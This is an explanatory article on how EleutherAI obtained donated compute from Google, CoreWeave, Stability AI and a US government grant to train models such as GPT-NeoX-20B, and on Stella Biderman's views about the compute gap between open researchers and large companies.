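# EleutherAI's compute sponsors and Stella Biderman's views on compute access

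## How EleutherAI got the hardware for its first models, 2020 to 2022

EleutherAI is a small non-profit AI laboratory. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, a chat platform, who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had described two months earlier and then offered only as a commercial service. Over the next two years the group trained several language models, all on borrowed hardware, and released them for free. Google lent the first chips, and CoreWeave, a young cloud company, lent the next ones.

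Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI. Stella Biderman joined early, and in its *FAQ*, parts of which date from October 2020, the group credits her with a leadership and coordination role. She was lead scientist and project manager on the biggest of the early models. When the group became a non-profit institute in early 2023, she took over as executive director and head of research, according to The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization*.

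A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. It contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means running text through the model and adjusting the parameters until the predictions improve. The final values are called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Researchers measure the training text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the work of training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Ordinary processors are far too slow for training, so laboratories use GPUs, which come mostly from Nvidia, or TPUs, which Google designs. Compute means the hardware together with the time it runs.

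### Google's free TPUs

On 3 July 2020, Leahy posted a link to a new paper about very large models on someone else's Discord server and proposed giving OpenAI "a run for their money". Gao replied "this but unironically", and within days they had their own server. The proposal was more practical than it sounded because Leahy already had access to chips. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that he still had a generous allotment of TPUs from an attempt to copy GPT-2, GPT-3's much smaller predecessor. The allotment came from the TPU Research Cloud (TRC), then called the TensorFlow Research Cloud, through which Google gives researchers free time on its chips.

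A graduate student who had used the same programme to copy GPT-2 thought Google ran it because it wanted its systems tested and wanted more published work that only runs on TPUs, since a company that builds on such work has to rent them. Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, quotes the student in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), his study of how models like GPT-3 spread from one developer to the next.

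The TPU time was preemptible, so Google could take the chips back when it needed them. TPUs then required Mesh TensorFlow, a library the volunteers came to hate. By 27 October 2020 they had started up a model with 100 billion parameters, but the largest they had finished training had 1.3 billion. VentureBeat reported in early 2021 that the team had concluded its TPU allotment could not train a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in under two years.

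EleutherAI had also considered pooling volunteers' GPUs over the internet, as Folding@home does, but decided against it. Training requires heavy communication between chips, they doubted that enough people would contribute to exceed the compute Google already gave them, and they had no good defence against a contributor sabotaging the run. They therefore looked for a single owner with many chips in one place.

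EleutherAI sought more hardware in this period. In its FAQ, it asked anyone with access to large quantities of processors to contact Black, and its stated plan for getting more TPU time was to ask "please, sir, may I have some more?" Six months after its founding, it took the first big offer of GPUs it received. Some accounts say it turned down offers of funding because it preferred Google's free chips, which fits poorly with this record, at least for hardware. It may have refused cash, but it doesn't mention a refusal in the FAQ or in its account of the first year.

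### The CoreWeave agreement

That offer came at the end of 2020. CoreWeave was then, in VentureBeat's description, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out machines for computer graphics and machine learning. Biderman announced the agreement on the Discord server on 2 January 2021. Neither side would pay the other. CoreWeave would provide the GPUs to train a GPT-3-scale model, and in exchange EleutherAI would thank the company publicly and prominently, distil the model (train a smaller one to imitate it, which makes it cheaper to run) and publish the weights for anyone to use.

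Biderman pointed out that the group had planned to distil and publish anyway, so on paper the only added obligation was to thank CoreWeave. She added that CoreWeave liked the idea of breaking Microsoft's monopoly. OpenAI had licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, and a small cloud company had nothing comparable to offer its customers.

Leahy gave a more commercial account of the deal in an interview with the researcher Toby Shevlane, which Cottier quotes. CoreWeave intended to buy more Nvidia GPUs and rent them to people training large models, but it had no machine-learning engineers who could work out what those customers needed. EleutherAI's volunteers would test the hardware to find out, and CoreWeave would then buy it. Leahy also said on a podcast, Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, that the group helped to test and debug machines CoreWeave was building and got to train on some of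 them in return. The volunteers therefore gave skilled labour in exchange for computing time, when by Leahy's estimate only a few dozen people in the world really knew how to train models of this kind.

CoreWeave also got a product, GooseAI, which it announced on 2 February 2022 as a joint venture with Anlatan, the company behind the story-writing service NovelAI (CoreWeave, 2022). GooseAI sold access to the finished model, GPT-NeoX-20B, and promised savings of more than 70%. Its interface was so similar to those of existing services that a customer could switch by changing two lines of code. EleutherAI released the weights a week later and described the delay as a thank-you to its compute donors (EleutherAI, 2022). CoreWeave recommended its own cloud to anyone who preferred to run the model themselves.

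The terms Biderman had listed a year earlier did not include the head start, and EleutherAI announced no distilled model alongside the full one, so the deal evidently changed a little. But the head start was a mild condition, because after seven days anyone could download the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, including by CoreWeave's competitors.

### A year of waiting

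In early 2021 the founders hoped to release a GPT-3-like model as soon as August. Then a worldwide GPU shortage kept CoreWeave from getting the chips. By summer the group had code that could handle 175 billion parameters but no machines to run it on.

EleutherAI still had TPUs from Google, its first sponsor. Around the start of 2021, the volunteers had used them to train two models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B (named for their parameters in billions), on the Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes of text that they had assembled themselves. They considered the models practice and left them on hard drives for months. When they published the weights on 21 March 2021, the demand surprised them, so they used the spare TPUs to train something larger while they waited for CoreWeave. Ben Wang, a contributor, wrote a new and simpler codebase that avoided Mesh TensorFlow, and in June 2021 the group released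 GPT-J-6B, which performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. It was the group's main language model of 2021. Without the TPUs, the shortage would have set the group back by most of a year.

CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the second half of 2021. According to EleutherAI's account of the period, the team had never used InfiniBand, the fast type of network that connected the servers, and the first results were poor. Getting the set-up right took two full weeks of trial and error. After starting the run, the volunteers realised they had forgotten about storage. They wanted to keep every checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so that researchers could later study how the model had developed, but the disk was too small to hold them all. Stopping seemed riskier than carrying on, so they decided to move the files to other storage by hand from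 time to time. More than once they forgot, and the run crashed when the disk filled up.

The team had to accept other problems. Developers normally try out many values for the settings that govern training, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explain in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that this was not feasible for a model this size, so they interpolated between the values that OpenAI had published for two sizes of GPT-3. They thought the resulting settings were almost certainly not the best. They also found a mistake in the model's architecture when it was too late in the run to start again. Later tests on small models suggested that the mistake made no difference, which was lucky, because a group with a single large cluster on loan gets roughly one attempt.

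EleutherAI had planned to release the model at the end of 2021. It was still improving after one pass through the Pile, so the group trained it on part of the text a second time and stopped in late January 2022.

### How large the run was

A common rule of thumb gives the compute for a training run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each token passes through the model once, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

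EleutherAI put the number of training tokens at 400 billion in its retrospective, but Black and colleagues report 150,000 training steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion in total. The second figure is more reliable because it follows from the settings published with the model, though the difference matters little here.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
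| GPT-NeoX-20B, retrospective's count | 20 billion | 400 billion | 4.8 × 10²² |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, paper's count | 20 billion | 472 billion | 5.7 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 therefore took between five and a half and seven times as much compute as the largest model that EleutherAI managed to train.

The hardware figures give a second estimate of the training compute. The cluster had twelve servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each. Each of the 96 GPUs sustained 117 trillion operations per second for 1,830 hours, or about eleven weeks, for a total of 7.4 × 10²² operations. This is noticeably more than the rule of thumb predicts, probably because the team had switched on a memory-saving option that makes the GPUs calculate some intermediate results twice instead of storing them. That raises the factor in the formula from 6 to about 8, and the estimate for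 472 billion tokens to 7.6 × 10²².

Besides the run, CoreWeave donated compute for testing, scaling experiments and evaluation, equivalent to another 920 hours on the same machines, or a third of the total. Altogether, it gave about 264,000 GPU-hours.

If the GPUs had kept up the same pace, a training run of GPT-3's size on this cluster would have taken about fourteen months. That is less than the two years or more the team expected from Google's TPUs, but it is a long time to depend on borrowed machines and on volunteers to clear the disk. Black, who led the engineering, told Cottier that they probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more GPUs from CoreWeave. Cottier was sceptical, and after reading a draft that said so, Black put the chance at 40 to 50%, which suggests that Black didn't see a lack of chips as the only obstacle.

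### What the donation bought

When its weights came out on 9 February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest dense language model that anyone could freely download. (A dense model uses all its parameters on every token.) The previous largest was a 13-billion-parameter model from Facebook's FairSeq project. Black and colleagues compared the two on 32 tests. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 and worse on four, with no clear difference on the other six. Counting models that companies had not released, it ranked thirteenth in size. The full GPT-3 still did much better on some tasks, answering 41% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 26% for GPT-NeoX-20B.

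The comparison with GPT-3 is incomplete because the team could not afford OpenAI's fees for all the tests. Models often do better when the prompt contains a few worked examples. The team tested its own models both with and without examples, but tested GPT-3 only without them. CoreWeave had given the group the use of 96 of the best GPUs on the market. This was worth a great deal, but the group could not use time on CoreWeave's machines to pay for queries to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API.

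In *EleutherAI*, a short history by members of the group, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) count every model from GPT-Neo to GPT-NeoX-20B as the largest public one of its kind at release, excluding an 11-billion-parameter model that did worse than much smaller ones. GPT-NeoX-20B held its record only briefly. In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which matched GPT-3 in size and whose weights researchers could request, and by the end of the year GPT-NeoX-20B was in a three-way tie for sixth place among open models. EleutherAI took this well. It had trained large models because researchers needed them and nobody else would release them, and now others did. Keeping volunteers was the harder problem in 2022. Those who had learned to train large models on donated GPUs could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year doing it elsewhere, and several of the leading ones left. Biderman then set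 about rebuilding the group with support from a new sponsor, Stability AI.

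## Stability AI, later sponsors and the question of independence

EleutherAI was so inactive from April to July 2022 that its members sometimes wondered whether it was over. Leahy and Black had started Conjecture, a company researching alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. Gao and Wang had gone to OpenAI. Louis Castricato, another member, was setting up CarperAI, a laboratory for training models on human preferences. Biderman was busy with BigScience, a large research collaboration outside the group. EleutherAI later described a vicious cycle in which people wanted to be where the activity was, so each departure encouraged the next. The group's main output under its own name in those months was a paper about VQGAN-CLIP, an image generator its members had built the year before.

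### Why unpaid work became the limit

A lack of chips does not explain the lull. According to Phang and colleagues, a project normally began with one member trying something out alone. That member recruited volunteers if the idea looked promising, and asked for time on the group's shared GPUs only once the plan was clear. If nobody had the time to lead a project, the group had nothing to run on the machines.

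The tuned lens project needed compute, but it also needed someone with time to work on it. The tuned lens is a method for reading off what a language model would predict at each stage of its internal processing. Biderman developed it in early 2022 with Igor Ostrovsky and a blogger known as nostalgebraist. Work stopped when Ostrovsky started a company and the others became too busy, and it resumed when Nora Belrose, a newer member of EleutherAI, took over. Belrose went on to several related projects and said she could not have done much of this work without EleutherAI's compute and volunteers.

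Leahy had already concluded that people won't do boring work unless someone pays them, and training a large model involves plenty of it. Biderman came to agree over the summer. She had job offers from companies that build language models, but she didn't think it would be right to stop working on open-source AI, so she drew up a plan to turn the group into a research institute. Meanwhile, she tried to revive work on the Discord server, where visitors could see it. She opened a channel for her own project, persuaded two other researchers to run theirs there, and helped current and former contributors find funding to work for EleutherAI part-time.

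When EleutherAI announced the institute in early 2023, it said its "biggest blocker" was that most contributors could not keep up frontier research on top of a forty-hour job. This explanation is convincing for a group that had chips on loan and had stopped trying to match the largest models, but it would have been less convincing during the GPU shortage in the summer of 2021.

### What Stability AI supplied

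Stability AI, the start-up best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion, made the revival possible. EleutherAI credits it with "critical support" in the second half of 2022 but doesn't specify how much was computing time and how much was money.

Shivanshu Purohit, who had volunteered since 2020, said in a March 2023 interview (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Currents 087*) that EleutherAI had slowed its push towards larger models because nobody but a very rich benefactor would keep paying for them. In 2022 Stability's chief executive offered to cover the costs of many open-source projects, including language models. Purohit joined Stability full-time at about the same time, and by the time of the interview he was both a research engineer there and EleutherAI's head of engineering.

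Stability therefore paid at least one salary, and it very probably supplied computing time too, since the bills Purohit mentioned were for training models. The salary alone was a substantial contribution, because EleutherAI credits Purohit and Hailey Schoelkopf with finishing Pythia, a set of models built for studying how a model changes during training. When EleutherAI released Pythia in December 2022, Biderman had been pursuing the idea for almost a year.

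Stability also hired away most of the members who had experience with text-to-image models, an area in which EleutherAI had been unusually inventive. In July 2021 OpenAI had released some image models that it considered safe to publish because they could draw only a fixed list of things. Six days later a member of EleutherAI had found a way to steer them with any written description. The pictures were worse than those of DALL-E, OpenAI's own text-to-image system, but the method saved tens or hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours of training, so it suited people with little hardware. Stability let the researchers it hired publish their work openly, and some, like Katherine Crowson, kept collaborating with their old colleagues. Even so, EleutherAI found that text-to-image research gradually moved off its server.

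### The non-profit and its backers

Biderman, Purohit and Curtis Huebner ran the new institute, under a board that included Leahy and Colin Raffel, a researcher at the University of North Carolina. EleutherAI said that more than twenty regular contributors were now doing research full-time. The Decoder took this to mean full-time work for EleutherAI, but the statement did not specify that. Purohit, for example, was on Stability's payroll, so the institute's own staff may well have been smaller.

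Purohit told The NonProfit Times that becoming a non-profit had allowed EleutherAI to receive funding from Stability and from Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts most openly released models. A group that exists only on a chat server can borrow chips quite easily, but it has no bank account and can't employ anyone, which probably helps explain why the early gifts were mostly hardware.

Biderman, posting on Reddit as StellaAthena, thanked six donors: Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Lambda Labs, Canva and Nat Friedman. Analytics India Magazine also listed Google's TPU Research Cloud. The kind of help they gave is documented for only some of them.

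| Backer | Business | Form of support |
|---|---|---|
| Google | AI models, chips and cloud | TPU time |
| CoreWeave | GPU rental | GPU time |
| Stability AI | AI models | A salary, project costs, later grants |
| Hugging Face | Hosting of AI models | Money |
| Lambda Labs | GPU rental | Unspecified, probably GPU time |
| Canva | Design software | Unspecified, probably money |
| Nat Friedman | Former head of GitHub | Unspecified, probably money |

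Six of the seven were companies, and Friedman had run one.

### Time on a government supercomputer

EleutherAI's largest known source of compute outside the technology industry was the US government. In a statement to a Senate forum in autumn 2023 (*EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*), Biderman said that EleutherAI shared a grant of supercomputer time with Mila, a Canadian research institute, and LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data. She called it the only major grant for advancing AI on the government's largest supercomputer.

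The grant came through INCITE, a Department of Energy programme that gives outside researchers time on the department's most powerful machines. Researchers compete for it each year with written proposals, and the winners receive computing time instead of money. The grant therefore couldn't pay salaries, which were what EleutherAI most needed help with by 2023. Winners also have to use the time for the research they proposed.

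The machines, Summit and Frontier, are at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Government laboratories had built them mainly for scientific simulation, and the hardware was awkward to use for language models. EleutherAI had written its training code for clusters like CoreWeave's, with recent Nvidia GPUs, but Summit had older Nvidia chips alongside IBM processors, and Frontier used AMD GPUs. Biderman said EleutherAI had worked closely with the Oak Ridge staff, taught them about language models and made it possible to train such models on both machines.

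As with CoreWeave, scarce expertise gave a very small organisation something to trade, at least until large numbers of other people had acquired it.

### Budget and staff up to 2026

By February 2025 EleutherAI's backers had changed. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put its annual budget at under $3 million and named four sources of grants. Stability and Hugging Face remained, and the other two were Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar.

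DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had recently reported spending about $6 million to train a chatbot, which people considered remarkably cheap. Biderman pointed out that this was double EleutherAI's entire budget of $3 million. EleutherAI could train its models because it still received free computing time. *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure*, an October 2025 Marketplace report, described it as operating on a tight budget, with grants and donated cloud services. That year, the group built its own models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, a study of whether removing dangerous biology from the training text makes a model safer to release.

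In late 2026 EleutherAI had 15 full- and part-time staff, plus about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It had twenty-odd full-time researchers in 2023, though the two figures may not cover the same roles. It now also runs programmes for others, including a yearly mentored research scheme and the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator, run with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. As its name suggests, the accelerator aims to make openly released models safer during pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Few outsiders can afford experiments at that stage, so an accelerator's usefulness to them depends heavily on how much compute it provides.

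FAR.AI, by far the richer partner, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 for its research and for building up the field, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is at least ten times EleutherAI's annual budget as the Chronicle reported it. FAR.AI's main supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with his wife Wendy, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The two partners in the accelerator have therefore both received money from the same foundation.

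### Independent of whom?

Biderman told Marketplace that she believed very strongly in independent research that requires no "buy-in, assistance or funding from these powerful tech companies". Yet technology companies had given EleutherAI most of the hardware it used for the work that made it known.

How badly these sponsorships conflict with Biderman's standard depends on which companies she meant. She had just been discussing research that AI developers might prefer not to publish because it could expose them to regulation or lawsuits, and she compared this to tobacco companies and lung cancer. If she meant AI developers, her standard is that researchers should not depend on the companies whose products they study. GPUs from CoreWeave or Lambda are then fairly harmless, since a company that rents out chips has no obvious reason to hide flaws in another company's language model. It does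 have a subtler interest in people believing that useful research takes many GPUs. Google is a harder case because it develops leading models, and Stability also sells models. If she meant large technology companies in general, EleutherAI has never met the standard.

EleutherAI clearly required help in 2021, even though "require", the word Biderman used, means more than accepting help. Google's TPUs kept the group productive while CoreWeave waited for chips.

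Sponsors affected EleutherAI's work, though there is no sign that they wanted to control it. CoreWeave's delivery problems determined the timing of EleutherAI's biggest model, and CoreWeave's customers could use that model a week before anyone else could download it. Stability had ordinary business reasons for hiring people who could build image generators, and EleutherAI lost a line of research as a result. Having its head of engineering, Purohit, on Stability's payroll was also a risk. If Stability had needed Purohit elsewhere or run out of money, EleutherAI could have lost a leader and a source of funding at the same time.

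Sponsorship may also have influenced what EleutherAI studied. EleutherAI attributed its move away from ever larger models to other organisations' releases, while Purohit said on The Jim Rutt Show that it happened because nobody would keep paying. Both explanations may well be true, so it is hard to say how free the choice was. Sponsors that never interfere with results can still have a large influence on research, because some experiments never find a sponsor.

 

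There is little evidence about whether sponsors interfered directly with EleutherAI's research. In its long account of 2022, EleutherAI mentions no sponsor that tried to steer or suppress a finding, but a group would be unlikely to publish that complaint about a company whose support it still needed. Its habit of publishing everything is better evidence of independence. Once the weights, code and training data are public, a sponsor can't take them back, and a sceptical outsider can repeat the analysis on hardware the sponsor didn't pay for.

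Researchers who work on a company's project have no such protection. Biderman gave the Senate forum the example of Baldur, a system for formal mathematical reasoning that Google built with several academics on top of Minerva, its mathematical language model. Google released neither model, and when the project ended, the academics lost access to the system they had helped create. EleutherAI reproduced Minerva with outside collaborators and released the resulting models, and academics at more than a dozen universities contacted it about using them. If CoreWeave had fallen out with EleutherAI in March 2022, the group would have lost its machines, but anyone could still have used GPT-NeoX-20B.

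Having several donors also helps. In 2023 Biderman thanked CoreWeave, Lambda, Canva and Friedman, among others. None of these four is among the grant-makers that The Chronicle of Philanthropy named in 2025, of which there were also four. Some may have kept giving computing time, which a journalist listing grants could easily leave out. But even if all four earlier donors had stopped, the institute was still running, with two foundations among its supporters.

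A prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than thirty times its annual budget, if it gave up its non-profit status. Biderman refused. OpenAI, by comparison, received about $137 million in donations in its first four years as a non-profit, before it restructured in 2019 so that it could take investors' money. Foundations still ask Biderman how they can know that EleutherAI won't "pull an OpenAI", and turning down that much money is about as good an answer as she could give. The refusal is evidence of her priorities, but EleutherAI still needs donated chips.

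Foundation money has its own connections to the industry. Much of it comes from fortunes made in technology, and in 2024 Omidyar Network bought a stake in Anthropic with the stated aim of keeping the company to its ethical commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the companies that have hired staff away from EleutherAI. According to the Chronicle, people who left for such companies saw their pay triple or quadruple. EleutherAI's entire 2025 budget, divided among the 15 people it lists in 2026, would come to less than $200,000 each. A donor of GPUs can't do much about this pay gap, and a large company can hire EleutherAI's researchers whether or not it has sponsored the organization.

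## Biderman's argument about the compute gap, and the evidence on it

The large companies' advantage over EleutherAI in computing power is far greater than their advantage in pay. GPT-NeoX-20B took about 5.7 × 10²² FLOP to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), put most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP. His statement covers some models that were the most capable of their time. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 1,750 times as much compute as GPT-NeoX-20B, or 2,100 times using EleutherAI's lower count of GPT-NeoX-20B's training tokens.

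The factor is smaller for the many models that used considerably less than 10²⁶, though it may be bigger for Anthropic's largest model. Replying to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and used 3 × 10²⁶ as a working guess for one of them, which would make the factor about 5,000.

This compares a 2022 run with 2026 models, and EleutherAI had stopped trying to match the largest models by then. It is fairer to ask what an outsider can get hold of now. Russell Wald, who runs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Marketplace in October 2025 that even the best-resourced universities typically have a few hundred advanced GPUs, against hundreds of thousands at the big technology companies. Suppose that each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, about three and a half times what EleutherAI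 got from each of CoreWeave's:

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 400 GPUs | Time on 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 5.7 × 10²² | 4 days | 12 minutes |
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 23 days | 67 minutes |
| A run at Anthropic's ceiling | 10²⁶ | 20 years | 14 days |

Real training runs don't divide this neatly across GPUs, and a small run would waste most of 200,000 GPUs. A good university could now repeat EleutherAI's 2022 record in under a week if no one else on campus used the machines, but it could not train a current Claude model.

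The gap looks less extreme when measured in money. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, said Anthropic had told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7, a leading model of early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That single training run cost roughly ten times EleutherAI's annual budget.

### Biderman's case against giving up

Biderman thinks the compute gap is real and harmful, but in *Don't Panic!*, a talk at MIT, she argued that "GPU poor" groups, those with few chips, remain essential to the development of large models. She said that institutions can get the compute to train such models, and that people who don't want to train one still have plenty of interesting work. She called it "deeply misguided" to conclude, as many people do, that large models have become too expensive for universities and non-profits to do leading work on,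 and that these institutions should settle for studying whatever the companies build.

Someone with a thousandth of Google's hardware can still invent a better training method or discover something important about an existing model, even if the compute gap doesn't close.

In *Doing Research that Matters*, a talk at Harvard, Biderman (2026) put more weight on the choice of problem. She granted that AI research increasingly feels like a game only industry can play, but she thought the field's favourite problems are often not its most important ones. She listed some wide-open problems that remarkably few people work on: how models acquire capabilities during training, whether the tests we give them measure anything meaningful, and how deployed systems affect real people.

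Biderman was less relaxed about the compute gap in a 2022 paper she co-wrote with Black and others. They justified releasing GPT-NeoX-20B partly because large models have many properties that "simply cannot be studied in smaller models", but warned that free weights don't give everybody access. Running the model cheaply took two high-end gaming graphics cards or one professional card, and fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) took much more hardware. They concluded that wide access to models requires wide access to computing infrastructure.

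The two positions are compatible as long as somebody trains large models and releases them. Outsiders can then study properties that only appear at scale without paying to train the models themselves. But their choice of problems depends on what the developers decide to release, which is uncomfortably close to the arrangement Biderman told her MIT audience to reject.

### Whether small groups still shape large models

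Biderman's evidence on this point is mostly historical. In her 2023 statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings where senators heard from people in the field, she called open-source researchers the "core innovation engine" of AI. She said that staff at universities and non-profits had done much of the work on the algorithms behind ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion, and on later improvements in efficiency and model design.

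That is true of some of her examples. Researchers at Stanford developed FlashAttention, which makes one of the most compute-intensive steps in a language model much faster. But for ChatGPT's underlying algorithm, she cited the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. That work came mainly from Google, and was "open" in the sense that it was published. The history is good evidence that publication speeds up progress, but weaker evidence that small budgets are enough.

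EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy was much more pessimistic. In 2021 he held that larger actors would outscale small ones, and the figures on who trains the biggest models support him. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter for compute among models of the same period. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, industry-only teams produced about 81%. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released that year, industry laboratories made 16 on their own, and academic institutions made one.

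These figures are shares, so they could fall even while academics trained larger models than ever. Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at the hardware behind 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. Groups with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other groups, and around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. They also named causes besides money. Large clusters need dedicated engineers, whom universities rarely employ, and many of the leading industrial laboratories belong to companies that rent out computing. Academics also have less reason to want large training runs, because a small improvement in a well-explored area is worth more to a company than to a scientist.

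In 2018 Google released BERT, an early language model that anyone could download. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used models of the BERT family more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Besiroglu and colleagues expected more such work, since most academic laboratories can't afford to build these models. Many researchers had evidently accepted the role of working with models that others built, though Biderman can reply that they should not.

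Having less compute than competitors may matter less over time. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the study, compares two developers who each start with a $1,000 model. The first multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, the historical rate, while the second keeps spending $1,000 a year. For both, better algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 each year and better chips multiply it by 1.4. The first developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 14 each year, and the second's by a factor of 3.9. Thompson finds that the gap in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, first widens and then narrows.

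A standard formula for loss makes it clear why:

loss = floor + k × C^(−a)

C is effective compute, k and a are constants, and the floor is the part of any text that nobody could predict. If both developers start with C = 1, the gap after t years is

gap = k × (3.9^(−at) − 14^(−at))

Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between them eventually does too. If a is 0.1, an illustrative value, the gap peaks after about five years. By the tenth year it is smaller, even though the big spender is then paying for about 366,000 times as much hardware.

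This calculation has two limitations. A small difference in loss can separate a model that can do a dangerous task from one that can't, and a safety researcher may care about exactly that task. The calculation also assumes both developers use the same algorithms. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do, and companies now keep much of it to themselves. An outsider who lacks their methods gets less out of every FLOP, so the factor of 2,000 understates the gap. Biderman's complaint to the senators that well-funded companies had decided "to stop sharing their research" may therefore matter as much as her request for hardware.

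### What researchers say they lack

Most AI researchers in the United States did not regard compute as their main problem in 2022. For *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and industry staff found through LinkedIn. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, mostly in June 2022. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

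Ninety per cent of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. Respondents had dropped or turned down projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43% had not turned one down for lack of compute in the previous two years.

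Heavy users were the exception. Respondents who had used more GPU-hours on their most demanding project worried more about having enough compute in future, and academics at the top of the range worried most. EleutherAI is clearly a heavy user, though its lull in 2022 came from a shortage of people with time to lead projects.

Academics and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours, but there may still be a divide in computing power, because an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one. If the NeurIPS papers are representative, industry researchers could do five times as much computing in the same number of hours.

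The survey has weaknesses that matter here. Gelles and colleagues had email addresses for about 31,000 people, and fewer than one in fifty answered. They also ran the survey before ChatGPT's release drew far more researchers towards large language models. And people who can't get compute tend to stop planning work that needs it. Gelles and Kinoshita gave this as the main explanation for their results in AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), writing that academics with little compute had already settled into subfields and projects that required less. One respondent said they deliberately chose such projects and reckoned there were "several lifetimes worth" of them.

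The survey is good evidence for Biderman's claim that there is plenty to do without a large training run. It is much weaker evidence on whether the research that nobody attempts would have been more valuable, because a survey of people who have adapted to a shortage can't measure what was lost to it.

### The case for public compute

Biderman's main message to the senators was that copyright law on AI training needed to be clearer. On compute, she asked for more Department of Energy investment in AI research and for funding for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a planned federal scheme to give researchers computing power and data. EleutherAI shared a grant to use supercomputers run by the department's laboratories, but she described that grant as an exception.

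She argued for public compute mainly by comparing the United States with France and China, which had both invested heavily in computing for their universities. At conferences she regularly met PhD students from those universities doing work that American students "would not dream of". Of the five largest publicly released language models, she said, only the smallest came from the United States. (This presumably leaves out Meta's OPT-175B, whose weights researchers had to request.) No American academic institution had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five had done so in France, China and the United Arab Emirates. She acknowledged that individual American academics had joined projects led by others, including EleutherAI.

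The conference encounters are anecdotes, but Besiroglu and colleagues also noticed that Chinese research organisations, with generous state support, produced a notable fraction of the large models from outside industry. Their count of academic models is harder to reconcile with Biderman's. They name ProtT5-XXL, a protein model trained at Oak Ridge with only 11 billion parameters, as the largest self-supervised model from an academically led team. Self-supervised models, which include language models, learn from raw data without human labels. Perhaps the counts differ because Besiroglu and colleagues classed the Chinese and French projects as collaborations.

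The United States as a whole was not short of chips. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Biderman described a shortage of access, which a country can have even if it owns most of the world's GPUs.

Biderman's claim about American universities is now out of date. In 2025 Marin, an open project led from Stanford, trained a 32-billion-parameter model, which supports what she said at MIT about institutions being able to obtain compute. But Marin's TPUs came from the Google research programme that lent EleutherAI its first chips, so Marin's success depended little on the public investment she had asked for.

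Switzerland is a better test of that investment. In September 2025 two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus under a licence that lets anyone use it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 110 times the compute of GPT-NeoX-20B and about a sixteenth of Anthropic's ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, then, a small country with a good public supercomputer can close most of the gap in raw compute. Apertus was still well behind the best commercial models when it came out, which fits the suspicion that FLOP alone understate the companies' lead. Its weaker performance may not matter much to researchers who need a large model whose training data they can inspect.

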